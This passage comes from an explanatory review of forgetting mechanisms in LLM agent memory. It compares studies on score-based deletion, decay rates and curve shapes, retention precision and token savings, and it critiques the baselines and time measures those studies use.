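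Rusu and colleagues scored each record on recency (with a 90-day half-life), past use, links and age, then deleted those below a cut-off. This removed 9.8% of the records and saved 9.5% of the storage. The share of correct answers fell from 30.0% to 28.4%, though the true effect could be anything from a loss of 3.8 points to a slight gain. They compared the result only with keeping everything. If each correct answer depended on one record, deleting the same share at random would lower the share of correct answers by about 2.9 points, which is within that range, so the experiment can't show that deleting by score is better than deleting at random.

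Kerestecioglu, Robsky and colleagues (2026) report a larger benefit in *Human-Inspired Memory Architecture for LLM Agents*. Their system at Microsoft processed 120,000 events from the issue tracker of the code editor VSCode, removing duplicates and letting old events fade. Its retention precision was 97.2%, against 75.4% for keeping everything, and the store was 58% smaller. Precision normally means the share of kept events that later prove useful, so it doesn't account for useful events the system deleted. Kerestecioglu and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to removing duplicates.

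The system with human-like forgetting did not outperform plain retrieval on questions about personal conversations. With 50 past sessions, the version that mainly removed duplicates scored 76.8%, against 78.4% for plain retrieval. With 475 sessions and a budget of 200,000 tokens for stored memories, the full system scored 70.1%, against 71.2% for plain retrieval, even though it retrieved 35 memories per question and plain retrieval only ten. Cutting the budget to 25,000 tokens lowered the full system's score to 38.8%. Deleting that much saves space but makes the system much less accurate, a serious drawback for an assistant expected to recall details.

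An agent that is learning what works can perform better if its records of old results fade at a moderate rate. In *More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026), an agent used a log of earlier successes and failures to choose among several ways of using its past experience. It did worse than at the default rate of fading both when old results kept their full weight and when they faded faster. The theory predicts recency under similar conditions, where old feedback is less informative because circumstances change, but too little feedback is unreliable.

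Reducing cost is the easiest aim to achieve, but the size of the saving depends on the baseline. *CAMeR* (Lai, 2026) reports using 83.2% fewer tokens than including the full history. Its system multiplies each memory's weight by its similarity to the question and retrieves the top five. Any method that retrieves five short memories would save a similar amount, with or without forgetting. Storage is often a minor expense, and the 9.5% that Rusu and colleagues saved was 42 megabytes. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) notes that many systems avoid deleting memories when storage is cheap.

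### When a human rate of forgetting is wrong for a machine

A simulated student should forget at a human rate, because it is meant to forget what a student would. If the aim is performance, the rate should be based on the machine's own work. Kerestecioglu and colleagues found that a half-life of about 29 days worked best for the issue tracker, and they suggest that the right value depends on the rhythm of the domain. That rate would be too fast for an agent that prepares annual tax returns, because a record unused for a year would have only 0.016% of its original weight when the agent needed it again. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends fast decay for customer service, where preferences change quickly, and slow decay for law and medicine.

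A forgetting rate can also be wrong because the test was too short to reveal the error. Lai reimplemented another system's forgetting curve, in which an unused memory's weight after *t* rounds of conversation is e^(−*t*/5). The memory keeps 37% of its weight after five rounds, but only two billionths after 100. Over 100 rounds, the average weight in that system fell to .036, and memories that nobody had asked about ended with higher weights than those that had been useful. Lai also blames exponential decay for a similar collapse in a second system. But that system's stated rate, e^(−0.01) per round, is almost identical to CAMeR's own 0.99, so something else must have caused the collapse, perhaps the way the reimplementation applied the decay.

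A forgetting curve can have the wrong shape as well as the wrong rate. Suppose an agent writes a sales report every Monday and needs last Monday's notes to do it. Those notes are seven days old, while the notes from Friday's meeting are three days old. Any curve that only falls with time favours Friday's notes, however slow the decay. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a more flexible curve that can delay forgetting or speed up its early phase, but that curve also only falls. The agent needs the day of the week as a cue, much as the Berlin diaries had spikes at multiples of seven days. If a user moves house, by contrast, the system should immediately mark the old address as replaced instead of letting it fade.

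How a system measures time also matters. Edogun and colleagues count turns of conversation so that the pace of a conversation doesn't affect memory. If a user mentions a headache and comes back a month later, the memory of the headache still has half its weight at the next message. Counting days instead would fix this, but would also weaken the details of an unfinished project while the user was on holiday.

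Developers could choose a forgetting rate the way Anderson and Schooler studied headlines, by recording which memories each task needed and plotting how often memories were needed against the time since their last use. Retrieval alone would not show that a memory was needed. In Edogun and colleagues' system, every retrieval restores a fact's weight whether or not the fact helped, so if the score included that weight, the same facts would keep ranking high. It is better to count only successful uses, as the activation-guided design does, but a useful memory that ranks too low to be retrieved will still look unneeded. Retrieving a few low-ranked memories at random would show how often that happens.
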